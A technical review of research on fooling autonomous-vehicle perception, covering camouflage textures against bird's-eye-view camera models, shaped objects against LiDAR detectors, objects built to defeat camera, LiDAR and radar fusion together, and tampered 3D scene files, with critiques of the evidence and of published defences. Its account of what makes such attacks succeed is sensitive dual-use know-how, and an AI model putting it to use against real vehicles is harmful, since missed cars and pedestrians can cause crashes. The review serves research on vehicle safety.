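All the attacks so far targeted detectors that process one image at a time, and the older camouflages hardly affect bird's-eye-view (BEV) models, which combine images from several cameras. When Lyu and colleagues applied the FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA camouflages to a simulated Audi e-tron, the average precision of BEVFormer-base, a six-camera BEV model, fell from 0.618 to between 0.559 and 0.593.

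Their own camouflage, BEVCA, targets the model's internal map. For each simulated scene they make two sets of pictures that differ only in whether the car is there, and run both through the model. The difference between the two resulting maps shows what the car contributes:

$$B_{\text{diff}}=|B_{\text{car}}-B_{\text{empty}}|$$

The optimiser then changes the texture to shrink this difference in the part of the map around the car. If it succeeded completely, that part of the map would look the same as for an empty road, and no later stage could recover the car. Lyu and colleagues also had to work out the car's position relative to each of the six cameras, so that neighbouring pictures show the same texture from consistent angles.

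The restriction to one part of the map is essential. A car takes up only about 3% of the map, so when the team used all of it, irrelevant differences obscured the signal and AP barely changed, at 0.612. With the restriction, AP fell to 0.191. Optimising against the final detection scores, as most earlier attacks did, lowered AP only to 0.564.

The choice of target also explains why the effect might carry over to other models, since many of them build a similar map and then use it for different tasks. On four other versions of BEVFormer, average AP fell from 0.65 to 0.33. One version's AP dropped from 0.721 to 0.285, but that of the smallest, BEVFormer-tiny, dropped only from 0.514 to 0.381. The three models that only mark which areas of the map contain vehicles lost about half their accuracy. One of them fell from an IoU of 0.609 to 0.307.

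Lyu and colleagues report that the black-box detectors' AP was on average 36.2% lower with BEVCA than with the best earlier camouflage, CNCA, which the same group produced in 2024. The comparison favours BEVCA because the team used its rivals' published textures unchanged, and those had been optimised for single images and other detectors. A fairer test would have re-optimised each rival method against BEVFormer. The test with final detection scores partly answers this objection, because it optimised the usual objective through BEVCA's own six-camera renderer and did no better than the older textures. Still, it is odd that a white-box attack on the scores themselves achieved so little, and a more careful version might do better.

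The averages also hide differences between views, as in the example of patterns A and B. Lyu and colleagues split the results for BEVFormer-base into 24 combinations of direction and distance. AP ranged from 0.001 to 0.641, and the highest value is above the overall figure for a normally painted car. They don't give the same breakdown for normal paint, so the very low values at long range may be partly due to distance, since the model is less accurate there anyway.

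### From the simulator to the street

For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues printed the texture, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a platform of six cameras. They did the same with CNCA and with normal paint. ASR here is the share of cases in which the detector found the normally painted car but missed the camouflaged one.

| Detector | ASR of CNCA | ASR of BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
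| BEVFormer-base (white-box for BEVCA) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Average of the three black-box detectors | 35.8% | 51.2% |

The black-box average of 51.18% is slightly higher than the white-box result only because of one detector, BEVDet-R50. Without it, the average is about 45%. BEVDet-R50 was also the easiest to fool with CNCA, so it is probably just fragile. Still, the street test is better evidence than the simulator test that the effect transfers between designs, because all the black-box detectors in the simulator were relatives of BEVFormer. BEVDet builds its map differently, by projecting features from the pictures forward onto the map, whereas BEVFormer starts from positions on the map and looks up the matching parts of the pictures.

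The test was also small, with 150 samples for each of the three paint jobs, all from one car and one print of each texture. Even if all 150 samples counted and were independent, an ASR near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. BEVCA's seven-point lead over CNCA on BEVDet-R50-CBGS could easily be chance, but its lead of about 20 points on the other three detectors probably isn't.

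A more serious gap is that the test included no car with a random pattern. Given the results of Phute and colleagues, some of the misses may come from the car's odd appearance rather than from the optimisation. CNCA serves as a partial control, and the comparison suggests that BEVCA's particular design accounts for at least 15 of the 51 points. The rest could come from either the optimisation or the odd appearance. The older patterns had little effect on BEVFormer in the simulator, so an odd appearance alone may not affect these models much, but nobody has tested this on the street.

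The simulator results have a weakness. BEVFormer learned from real street pictures, and it detected even the normally painted car poorly in CARLA's pictures, with an AP of 0.309. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained each model briefly on 500 simulated samples before testing it, which raised BEVFormer's AP to 0.618. (They separately retrained the models on camouflaged pictures as a defence.) *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) also trained its detectors on CARLA data before attacking them. Because of this extra training, Lyu and colleagues' main results describe models that nobody would install in a car. However, they also published results for the original models. BEVFormer's AP fell from 0.309 to 0.080 without the extra training, a drop of 74%, compared with 69% after it, so the training did not create the effect. The initial AP of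 0.309 does show that CARLA's pictures differ from real ones in ways that matter for detection, and BEVCA's texture comes entirely from CARLA's pictures.

Other teams have measured the same gap on model cars. Each row in the next table shows how an attack performed on both sides of that gap. The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked.

| Work | Physical object | Detector | In the simulator | In photographs |
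|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Toy car | YOLOv5 (black-box) | Correct detections fell from 92% to 32% | Fell from 100% to 65% |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model | YOLOv3 (white-box) | AP fell from 0.53 to 0.02 | AP fell from 0.91 to 0.28 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model | Convolutional detectors (black-box) | ASR of 82% | ASR of 73% |

Every attack was weaker outside the simulator, but none failed completely. Lou and colleagues' result is the most informative, because R-PGA was designed to close this gap and was tested on the same detector it had been optimised against. The detector's AP was 0.18 in normal light, but rose to 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light.

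Tests on model cars are also easier than real traffic. Lou and colleagues photographed theirs from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which at that scale corresponds to roughly 5 to 12 metres from a real car. A vehicle in traffic has to detect obstacles from much farther away, through more air and with far fewer pixels covering the pattern. A full-size car is also harder to cover, because a flat print stretches and wrinkles over curved panels. Lyu and colleagues name this deformation and the lighting as likely causes of the pattern's weaker effect outside the simulator, and leave measuring each one's contribution to future work.

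## Can an object's shape fool LiDAR, and does adding other sensors help?

A camouflage pattern changes an object's colours, but LiDAR measures distance, so a camouflaged car looks much like any other car in a point cloud. To fool a LiDAR detector, an attacker has to change the object's shape or put something next to it. Researchers have done both since 2019, first in simulation and then with physical objects and real sensors. The early success rates look high, but a 2025 comparison found that a plain sphere on a car's roof sometimes did as much harm as an optimised shape. Adding a second or third sensor can defeat an object designed without that sensor in mind. It has helped far less against objects designed to fool all the sensors together, though most of the designers in those tests knew how the victim's system worked internally.

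### What a laser scan keeps of a shape

A spinning LiDAR fires its beams at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. A flat surface of width $w$ and height $h$ that faces the sensor from a distance $r$ returns about

$$N \approx \frac{w\,h}{r^{2}\,\Delta_h\,\Delta_v}$$

points, where $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_v$ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring beams, in radians.

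Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, which is close to the 64-beam sensor used in many of the experiments below. At 20 metres, neighbouring points are about 7 centimetres apart horizontally and 14 centimetres apart vertically, so a half-metre square returns about 25 points. At 40 metres both gaps double, and the same square returns an average of about six. Depending on where the beams fall, three or four columns and one or two rows of points land on the square, so the actual count ranges from three to eight and can change when the car moves a few centimetres.

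Tilting a face of an object moves its points nearer or farther away. A bump on a car's roof reflects beams that would otherwise have passed over the car, which adds points on the bump and removes points behind it. A distant object has so few points that a handful in unusual places can change the detector's output. LiDAR also records the strength of each return, which depends partly on the material. Cheng and colleagues set this value to zero throughout their comparison to isolate the effect of geometry.

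In these attacks, the LiDAR still records points from the object, but the network then fails to recognize them as a car or a pedestrian. A vehicle that braked for any large cluster of unrecognized points might well stop anyway.

### Bending a mesh until the detector loses it

In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) presented LiDAR-Adv, to their knowledge the first attack of this kind. LiDAR-Adv starts from a cube mesh and moves its corners. After each change, it casts simulated beams at the mesh, inserts the resulting points into a real street scan and runs the detector from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform.

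As with textures, the optimiser needs a gradient, but Apollo's preprocessing doesn't provide a useful one. It sorts the points into grid cells and passes on summaries such as the number of points in a cell and their greatest height. Each point is either inside a cell or outside it, so moving a point slightly usually leaves the cell's count unchanged, and otherwise changes it abruptly by one. LiDAR-Adv replaces this count with a gradual one, in which a point near a boundary belongs partly to both cells, much as differentiable rendering treats pixels at an edge.

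A year later, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presented an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car. The optimiser lowers the sum of two penalties. The first, for detection, covers every proposed box that overlaps the real car and has more than minimal confidence. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car, so if an attack suppressed only the best one, the next would take its place. The penalty grows with both overlap and confidence, so a box with a confidence of 0.9 adds about three times as much to it as an equally well-placed box at 0.5.

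The second penalty keeps the shape manufacturable. Without it, the optimiser could pull single corners out into thin spikes that would be hard to make and that few beams would hit. The penalty measures how far each corner lies from the average position of its neighbours, which favours smooth surfaces. Fixed limits stop the object from growing. LiDAR-Adv uses a similar term, which increases when neighbouring corners move in different directions or when any corner moves far.

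Cao and colleagues tested objects of two sizes at 45 combinations of position and orientation. Apollo missed the smaller one, half a metre across, in 32 cases (71%) and the larger one, three quarters of a metre across, in 23 (51%). The larger object may be harder to hide because, by the sampling formula, it returns more than twice as many points. When an evolutionary search designed the objects without using the model's internals, Apollo missed the smaller one in 28 cases and the larger one in 16, so white-box access added four misses for the smaller object.

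The team also printed an object and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames. It also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames, which suggests that this early version of Apollo was unreliable at detecting boxes anyway.

Tu and colleagues tested their rooftop object on KITTI, a widely used public set of street recordings. Their headline result is that the object hid 80% of the cars that a detector called PIXOR had found without it. The rate was 57.5% on PointPillars, a detector that several later studies also use, and 32.3% on PointRCNN, with objects optimised against each of those detectors. An object optimised against PIXOR hid the car from PointPillars only 8% of the time.

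PointRCNN probably resists the attack because it proposes a box for every point. A nearby car returns so many points that the attack can't suppress all the boxes, and the attack almost never succeeded close to the sensor. An approaching vehicle would therefore have detected the car eventually, though perhaps late.

The measure also favoured the attack, because a predicted box counted as a detection only if its IoU with the true box exceeded 0.7. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a sideways error of about 30 centimetres fails that test, so the detector may have found some of the "hidden" cars but placed them slightly wrong.

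Tu and colleagues also put models of ordinary furniture and sports equipment on a car's roof without optimising them, and PIXOR missed the car in 14% to 27% of cases. Small deformations that left the objects easy to recognise raised this to between 23% and 69%. Part of the weakness therefore exists even without an attacker, because the detector had rarely seen a car with a strange load.

Tu and colleagues never built their object, and the sampling problem makes building one harder. *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explained why printed objects often work less well than expected. The optimiser moves the object's corners, but the beams mostly hit the faces between them. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points at 50 metres are 17.5 centimetres apart, so a smaller dent or spike may appear in one scan and not the next. The method keeps the features that matter for detection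 and simplifies the rest, so that sparse beams are more likely to capture the optimised shape.

This raised the success rate by about 39% on average in their tests. With a real LiDAR, the detector missed the car 71.4% of the time on average over a 12-metre approach. The attacker needs to know where the LiDAR sits on the victim's vehicle and how finely it scans, but could usually learn both from a public manual and by looking at a similar car.

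### A plain sphere does some of the work

The optimiser in Tu and colleagues' attack starts from a sphere, so an unchanged sphere is a natural control. They tested one and reported little effect on PIXOR. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on five other detectors, using the earlier attack with its original settings and their own improved version. The table shows how much each object reduced AP on KITTI, as a share of the detector's normal AP. AP is calculated from 3D boxes in the first three columns and from only the boxes' outlines seen from above in the last two. For the improved attack, the table gives the better of two versions.

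| Detector | Plain sphere, 3D | Tu and colleagues' attack, 3D | Improved attack, 3D | Plain sphere, from above | Improved attack, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26% | 36% | 44% | 7% | 24% |
| PointRCNN | 15% | 22% | 37% | 10% | 27% |
| PV-RCNN | 22% | 7% | 32% | 7% | 14% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11% | 21% | 30% | 1% | 15% |
| SECOND | 10% | 13% | 17% | 1% | 8% |

On PV-RCNN, the older attack did worse than the sphere it started from. The improved attack beat the sphere in every KITTI test, but in CARLA the same objects lost that advantage on three of the detectors. The sphere reduced the 3D score of PV-RCNN by 41%, Voxel R-CNN by 32% and SECOND by 47%, and the optimised shapes did no better. On PointRCNN, the optimised shapes still did better, reducing the score by 62% compared with 48% for the sphere.

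One possible reason for the gap between the 3D columns and the view from above is that an object on the roof makes the predicted box too tall, which reduces the overlap in three dimensions but leaves the car's outline on the road correct. A planner needs that outline to stop in time. Measured from above, the sphere had little effect on KITTI, and the optimised shapes reduced the detectors' AP by between 8% and 27%. These relative falls in AP can't be compared directly with the 80% from 2020, which is a share of cars, but they do suggest a more modest effect.

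The objects transferred inconsistently between detectors. An object optimised against PointRCNN cut the 3D score of PointPillars by as much as 57%, more than the objects designed for PointPillars itself. Objects optimised against Voxel R-CNN were hardly more effective against other detectors than the plain sphere. Cheng and colleagues also printed an object, put it on a small model car and showed that the effect could carry over to a real LiDAR, but they did not include this demonstration in their formal evaluation or report a success rate for it.

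### One change, or several objects at once

In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of change affect LiDAR detection most, using pedestrians instead of cars. In the CARLA simulator, they altered a walking figure in one respect at a time. They masked parts of the body in two ways, which they call changes of topology and of connectivity, and changed the strength of the laser's return. Then they gave the unaltered figure everyday objects to carry. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of six detectors still found the pedestrian in the first of three simulated scenes.

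| Change | PointRCNN | IA-SSD | SAFDNet | VoxelNeXt | HEDNet | PDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 91 | 83 | 87 | 81 |
| Topology | 52 | 23 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 81 |
| Connectivity | 82 | 71 | 83 | 73 | 80 | 67 |
| Strength of return | 74 | 73 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 70 |
| Objects carried | 38 | 32 | 36 | 26 | 30 | 21 |

The change of topology reduced IA-SSD's performance by 60 percentage points and barely affected PDV. The two detectors it hurt badly, PointRCNN and IA-SSD, both work on individual points, while the others group points into cells at some stage. Only the carried objects hurt all six detectors, and the same pattern held in the other two scenes. A person carrying a large load produces a point cloud that no longer has the outline of a person, however the detector processes it.

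The team then automated the search using a text-to-3D generator, which turns short descriptions of a person carrying something into 3D models, and an optimiser, which looks for the descriptions that most reduce the detector's confidence. The search draws on a fixed set of real objects, so the results can be built without printing anything. Averaged over the six detectors, the optimised combinations succeeded in 87.7% of cases.

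Random descriptions succeeded in 71.0% of cases, so most of the effect comes from people carrying things and much less from the search. This is arguably worse for safety than a clever attack would be, because the same detectors could accidentally miss a removal worker carrying an awkward load. The 87.7% is also a poor measure of how much an attacker gains from optimisation.

In the physical test, people walked towards a stationary vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR on a test field. The six detectors missed the person carrying the chosen objects 82% to 91% of the time. When the person moved sideways, as if crossing the road, the miss rates were lower, at 72% to 83%. With only 32 beams, the miss rates rose to between 91% and 96%, so a denser scan helps only slightly. Li and colleagues give no miss rate for participants who carried nothing in this test, so the physical results have no control.

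All of this concerns LiDAR alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that modern vehicles usually also have cameras, and a camera might easily detect a person holding a box.

### One object against every sensor

Many researchers have recommended sensor fusion as a general defence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this recommendation assumes an attacker can't fool all the sensors at once, so at least one still supplies what the system needs to detect the object. If an object fooled each of three detectors half the time, and the errors were unrelated, it would fool all three only one time in eight.

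The sensors' errors may not be independent, though, if someone designs an object to cause all of them. Changing an object's shape affects both the LiDAR and the camera, because dents also alter the outline and shading in the image, whereas a sticker affects only the camera. The 2021 attack, MSF-ADV, deforms the mesh of an ordinary object and lowers the confidence of the camera and LiDAR detectors at the same time.

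Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked systems that combine radar with cameras and LiDAR. Radar software discards echoes below a certain threshold, since it would otherwise report every tree and lamp post. The team mounted small objects on a car, or held them near it with drones, to weaken its radar echo until it fell below this threshold. The objects also disturb the camera and LiDAR.

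Both teams count an attack as successful only when every sensor's own detector misses the target. Under this strict test, a successful attack defeats even the most cautious way of combining separate detectors, which is to report an object whenever any one of them finds it. The table separates the results by setting.

| Setting | MSF-ADV: camera and LiDAR | Zhu and colleagues: camera, LiDAR and radar |
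|---|---|---|
| Object added digitally to recorded street scenes | Missed in 91% to 100% of 100 scenes, depending on object and system | Missed in 94% of 100 scenes, with simulated radar |
| Scale model in front of real sensors | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Not tested |
| Real sensors on a full-size vehicle with a person driving | LiDAR only: missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 90% of 351 frames |
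| Driving software making the decisions | Simulated car crashed in 100 of 100 runs, and in none with a normal object | Apollo's planner, given the perception results, hit the car in both scenes |
| Self-driving car in public traffic | Not tested | Not tested |

MSF-ADV has the better control. Cao and colleagues gave the same object random dents of about the same average size, and these fooled both detectors in only 8% of scenes, compared with 100% for the optimised shape. Unlike with the rooftop sphere, the optimisation clearly caused the failures.

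Its physical evidence is more limited than the headline result suggests. The frames from the full-size vehicle were recorded on a rarely used road with no other traffic, using a cube made early in the project and an older Apollo model. That model detected an unaltered cube in 84 of 99 frames. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so the camera and the LiDAR recorded the same physical object only in the scale-model test. The 20 positions in that test correspond to a patch about 40 centimetres square, little more than three metres from the sensors. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under half a second, so it must brake much earlier, at distances the test did not cover. In digital tests, the attack did work at distances from 5 to 35 metres, with success rates above 95% when the team used EOT.

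The 100 simulated crashes all happened on one road with the object in one place, so they show that the result is repeatable in that scene.

The three-sensor test used a full-size car with all its sensors running. Before the attack, the LiDAR, camera and radar detectors found the parked target in 97%, 99% and 100% of frames as the test car drove towards it. With the objects in place, they found it in 4%, 7% and 0%. Fusion still helped a little in the last stretch, between 10 and 5 metres from the target, though the test car was probably too close to stop by then. In that stretch, the LiDAR detector found the target in 9% of frames and the camera detector in 16%, and together they found it in 24%. The two rarely succeeded in the same frame, so combining them kept nearly every detection that either one made.

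When Zhu and colleagues placed the same objects at random positions in the recorded scenes, they fooled all three sensors only 1% of the time, so clutter near a car doesn't explain the result. The road test did not include this comparison.

Both attacks assume a very well-informed attacker. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows the fusion system completely, models the street in advance, and chooses the weather and the target vehicle. MSF-ADV also worked about 75% of the time on systems it was not optimised against. However, the four systems combined two LiDAR models and two camera models, so most pairs shared a model, which weakens the evidence that the attack transfers to other systems.

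### Which combinations are harder to fool?

Adding a sensor helps most clearly when the attacker did not plan for it. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier rooftop object, designed to fool cameras and LiDAR, on their recorded scenes. The camera's detector found the car in 1% of cases and the LiDAR's in 51%, but radar found it every time, so a system that accepted a detection from any one sensor never missed the car. Adding radar therefore defeats existing objects of this kind, at least until attackers design for radar too.

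A system that accepts an obstacle report from any one sensor also accepts every sensor's false alarms. If each of three detectors reported a phantom obstacle in one frame out of a thousand, at unrelated moments, the combined system would report one in about three frames out of a thousand. Developers who want to avoid needless braking therefore have a reason to require agreement between sensors, but requiring agreement makes an attack easier.

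Many newer systems use a neural network that merges sensor data before detecting objects. Cao and colleagues did not test such networks in 2021, because both platforms they attacked combine separate detections by fixed rules. Zhu and colleagues attacked six of these newer systems, all of which had detected every target car before the attack. They also estimated how much each system relies on each sensor, expressed as shares that add up to 1. To do this, they altered one property of the objects at a time, choosing properties that mainly affect one sensor, and measured how much the final confidence changed.

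| System | Cars still found under attack | Reliance on LiDAR | Reliance on camera | Reliance on radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 8% | 0.81 | 0.19 | No radar |
| RadarNet | 2% | 0.90 | No camera | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | 4% | No LiDAR | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | 0% | No LiDAR | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | 0% | No LiDAR | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | 10% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

None of these designs was robust. HD-FPNet, the only one with all three sensors, did best, but the difference between 10% and 8% is too small to be meaningful with 100 scenes.

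The reliance figures are more useful than the ranking. RRPN uses a camera and a radar, but its output depends almost entirely on the radar, so an attacker could nearly ignore the camera. BEVFusion, a well-known camera-and-LiDAR model, relies on LiDAR for about four fifths of its decision. Training a network to combine sensors doesn't necessarily make it rely on them equally, especially if one is usually the most informative. When the network relies mostly on one sensor, the others can improve accuracy in normal conditions without adding much security.

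WBFusion, which merges the final bounding boxes from separate detectors, was the most balanced system in the comparison, with shares of 0.37 for LiDAR, 0.35 for the camera and 0.28 for radar. An attacker has to fool every sensor in a system like that. Zhu and colleagues' objects could do this in 94% of recorded scenes, so balance makes an attack harder but not impossible.

Few studies have tested fusion directly. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, and only a handful targeted fusion. Sixteen of the 48 proposed a defence based on several sensors, often without evidence that it would stop the attack. Most of the studies relied on simulation or recorded data. Khan and colleagues added a fusion attack, but it beams false signals at the sensors and was only simulated, so it provides little evidence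 about physical objects.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues suggested fusing several cameras and LiDAR units with overlapping views from different positions on the vehicle, because an object would then have to mislead detectors from several angles at once. This idea still looks worth testing. Cao and colleagues did not try it, and Zhu and colleagues' test car had only one sensor of each type, whereas Waymo's robotaxis carry several.

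## Can a shared 3D scene file carry hidden misleading content?

A misleading object in a 3DGS file only has to work in images rendered from that file, whereas one on the street has to work in real light and often against several kinds of sensor. The format also allows effects that paint does not, such as a car that looks normal from the street and like a patch of grass from above. In the fullest test so far, six detectors missed a car disguised this way in 65.4% of the views in which they had found the unaltered car. Two published defences restored very few of the lost detections, but they were built to stop other attacks. Comparing the file with a trusted original would probably work much better, though nobody seems to have tested this on hidden content of this kind.

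### Why developers use other people's scenes

A recorded drive shows a street only from where the cameras were. If a company moves its software from a saloon car to a lorry with cameras a metre higher, the old recordings won't match the lorry's view. But the company can build a 3DGS scene from those recordings and render it from the new camera positions.

NVIDIA offers more than 1,500 reconstructed driving scenes for training perception models, each about 20 seconds long and captured from six camera views. A developer renders a scene for the target vehicle's cameras, cleans up the frames with a second program and trains the model on the result. According to NVIDIA, both precision and recall rose in one internal driving programme that used this method.

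Developers also use the same scenes for testing. NVIDIA's *Get Started with NuRec* directs them to download ready-made scenes from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and load them into a simulator. CARLA, the simulator used in most of the camouflage research, has instructions for doing so.

Tampering with one large company's scenes would be harder than uploading an altered scene to a site that is open to anyone.

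### One object, two appearances

The colour of a blob in a 3DGS file is a function of the viewing direction. Take a grey blob on a car's roof, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. Suppose the file gives the blob this brightness:

$$c(\theta) = 0.7 - 0.4\cos\theta$$

The brightness is 0.3 from straight above, a dark grey like asphalt, and 0.7 from the side, a light silver. At 45 degrees it is 0.42, still closer to asphalt than to silver. Scene files typically use nine such terms for each colour channel, which lets the colour change faster with viewing angle. But every term is smooth, so a disguise can't disappear abruptly at a chosen angle, and part of it tends to remain visible from nearby angles.

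The idea is older than 3DGS. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores a scene in a neural network instead of as blobs, and the IPA-NeRF attack (2024) planted images in NeRFs that appeared only when the scene was viewed from chosen directions. *StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that the same approach mostly fails on 3DGS. If one photograph shows a dog on the lawn and all the others show an empty lawn, the software treats the dog as an error and smooths it away. StealthAttack avoids this by placing the false object's blobs where the other cameras can't see them and adding noise to the other photographs. The evaluation measured image similarity and did not run a detector.

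CLOAK, the first of three attacks by Hull and colleagues, altered 100 of the 210 pictures used to build a scene. The car had a road texture in 80 overhead pictures and a stop sign on it in 20 pictures from directly behind, while the other 110 showed it as normal. They report that the detector YOLOv8 then missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

Many of the 78 misses would probably have happened without any tampering. YOLOv8 also missed the car in more than a quarter of the normal views, and the test had no overhead views of a normal car for comparison. In the team's later work, YOLOv8's AP was only 0.31 to 0.47 for three ordinary cars seen from above.

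DAGGER, the white-box attack from the same paper, adjusts the colours of the blobs in the finished file. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. The paper shows several such errors, including a car labelled as an elephant, but gives no success rate across viewing angles.

### ComplicitSplat and its six detectors

In ComplicitSplat, the attacker uses an image generator to repaint an object in a few renders of a downloaded scene. The attacker then refits the scene to match the repainted pictures from the chosen angles and the original scene from all others. Matching the original hides the disguise from those other angles. When Hull and colleagues dropped this requirement for two of their scenes, the disguise spread well beyond the intended angles.

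The team used synthetic scenes, scenes built from their own photographs, and files from public websites. They disguised objects ranging from a lemon to a horse, but calculated success rates for only two cases, a car seen from above and a stop sign seen from the ground. The table shows how often each detector missed or mislabelled the disguised object, counting only views in which it had found the undisguised object.

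| Detector | Views with the untouched car found | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 126 | 43% | 11% | 48% | 20% |
| YOLOv5 | 119 | 65% | 31% | 48% | 40% |
| YOLOv8 | 50 | 98% | 100% | 58% | 48% |
| YOLOv11 | 92 | 58% | 82% | 63% | 52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65 | 88% | 89% | 84% | 47% |
| DETR | 57 | 75% | 42% | 54% | 38% |
| All views pooled | 509 | 65.4% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 40.3% |

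Success rates varied widely between detectors. The road disguise fooled YOLOv8 every time and YOLOv3 about one time in nine. The pooled rate adds up views from all the detectors, so those that found the untouched car more often count for more, although Hull and colleagues write that no single detector dominates it. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 supply nearly half of the 509 car views. If each detector counted equally, the rate would be 71% for grass and 59% for road.

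The 95% confidence interval for the grass disguise runs from 61.3% to 69.6%. According to the paper, this is too narrow because neighbouring views are nearly identical, so they aren't independent trials.

The attack was also less effective in a scene built from photographs of a real car, where average AP across the six detectors fell from 0.55 to 0.35. For the synthetic car disguised as grass, it fell from 0.53 to 0.20.

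### A disguise that would fool people too

The grass disguise would also fool a person looking from above, so a detector output of "no car" is correct for that image. The 65.4% is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in detectors, and better detectors wouldn't solve the problem. The road disguise is a partial exception because it leaves the car's outline visible, so people might well still recognise a car that YOLOv8 missed.

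The overhead views came from 12 to 30 metres above the car, where a drone might fly but a driverless car's cameras never are. The detectors found even the untouched car in only about half of these views. The stop sign is more relevant to road vehicles, and the detectors found the untouched sign about 82% of the time.

The study was also purely digital, and ordinary paint couldn't reproduce a disguise that changes with the viewing angle. Someone could paint a roof to look like road and leave the doors unchanged, but that would be traditional camouflage, which doesn't require a 3DGS file.

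When Hull and colleagues removed all angle-dependent colour from the format and repeated the grass attack, the average AP for the disguised car was 0.23, hardly better than the 0.20 with it. A developer therefore can't restore the lost detections by stripping out angle-dependent colour. The roof is barely visible from the ground, so it can look different from above without angle-dependent colour, which mainly helps to conceal changes on surfaces that people see from many sides.

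The largest gap in the evidence is how a tampered scene affects a developer who downloads and uses it. Hull and colleagues ran ready-made detectors on the tampered scenes, but they did not train a detector on one and then test it on real streets. In training, the developer's labels might mark a car where the picture shows only grass, which could teach the model to detect cars in lawns or just make it slightly less accurate. One bad scene among 1,500 might have no measurable effect. The more immediate risk is in testing, where a single scene can decide whether a system passes, and a detector could fail for missing a car that was not visible in the picture.

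### Two defences built for other attacks

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poison-splat*, presented an attack that increases the computation needed to build a scene. 3DGS software adds blobs wherever it finds fine detail, so adding faint noise to the photographs makes it create far more blobs than the scene needs. The aim is to slow down or crash a company's computers, not to mislead a detector.

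*DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) present defences against this attack. DefenseSplat uses a wavelet transform to split each photograph into coarse and fine parts, then discards the fine part. In the simplest version, the software replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. Suppose noise has turned four equal pixels of brightness 0.50 into 0.48, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.52. Both averages are 0.50, so the noise disappears. But if a disguise has darkened all four pixels to 0.30, both averages are 0.30 and the disguise remains.

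The filter works well against its intended target. On one standard set of scenes, Poison-splat raised the average number of blobs from 2.6 million to 5.9 million and the building time from 38 minutes to 61. DefenseSplat brought these down to 2.2 million blobs and 34 minutes. On clean photographs, the filter caused a small loss of sharpness.

Before releasing a scene, its owner can use *DEGauss* (2025) to add slight changes meant to disrupt later editing with generative image software. *AdLift* (2026) offers the same kind of protection. Neither can help a developer who has already downloaded a tampered file, and an attacker can pick a scene whose owner never protected it.

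Hull and colleagues tested each defence as it was meant to be used. For DefenseSplat, they rendered the tampered scenes, filtered the renders and built new scenes from them. For DEGauss, they protected clean scenes before attacking them. The table shows the percentage of views in which a detector found the object, averaged over all six detectors.

| Disguise | Untouched | Tampered | Tampered, with DefenseSplat | Tampered, with DEGauss |
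|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| Car as road | 52.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5 | 26.3 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| Stop sign as ball | 82.5 | 28.8 | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| Chair as flooring | 82.4 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Horse as zebra | 64.4 | 34.6 | 32.6 | 42.9 |
| Overall | 70.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 |

The attack cost the detectors 44.5 percentage points overall, and DefenseSplat won back 2.7 of them:

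$$\frac{28.3-25.6}{70.1-25.6}=\frac{2.7}{44.5}\approx 6.1\%$$

The same calculation gives 2.5% for DEGauss. (The tampered rates don't quite fit the earlier success rates. If the clock disguise removes 58.6% of detections, at least 34% of views should still show a recognised stop sign, not 26.3%. The two experiments must have used different views or settings.)

DefenseSplat's result is roughly what its design would suggest, because the filter keeps large areas of colour, and a lawn or a clock face painted over an object consists mostly of these. The filter also blurs what remains of the real car, which may be why the detectors did worse on the grass disguise with the defence than without it.

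DEGauss's 2.5% is an average of very different results. It restored about half of the lost detections for the stop sign disguised as a ball, but with the car, the detectors found almost nothing. Without the two car rows, the average would be about 26%. The comparison doesn't include a protected car that was left unattacked, so the protective changes themselves may have made the car hard to recognise. That would fit with *GuardMarkGS* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which states that DEGauss can noticeably degrade a scene's appearance.

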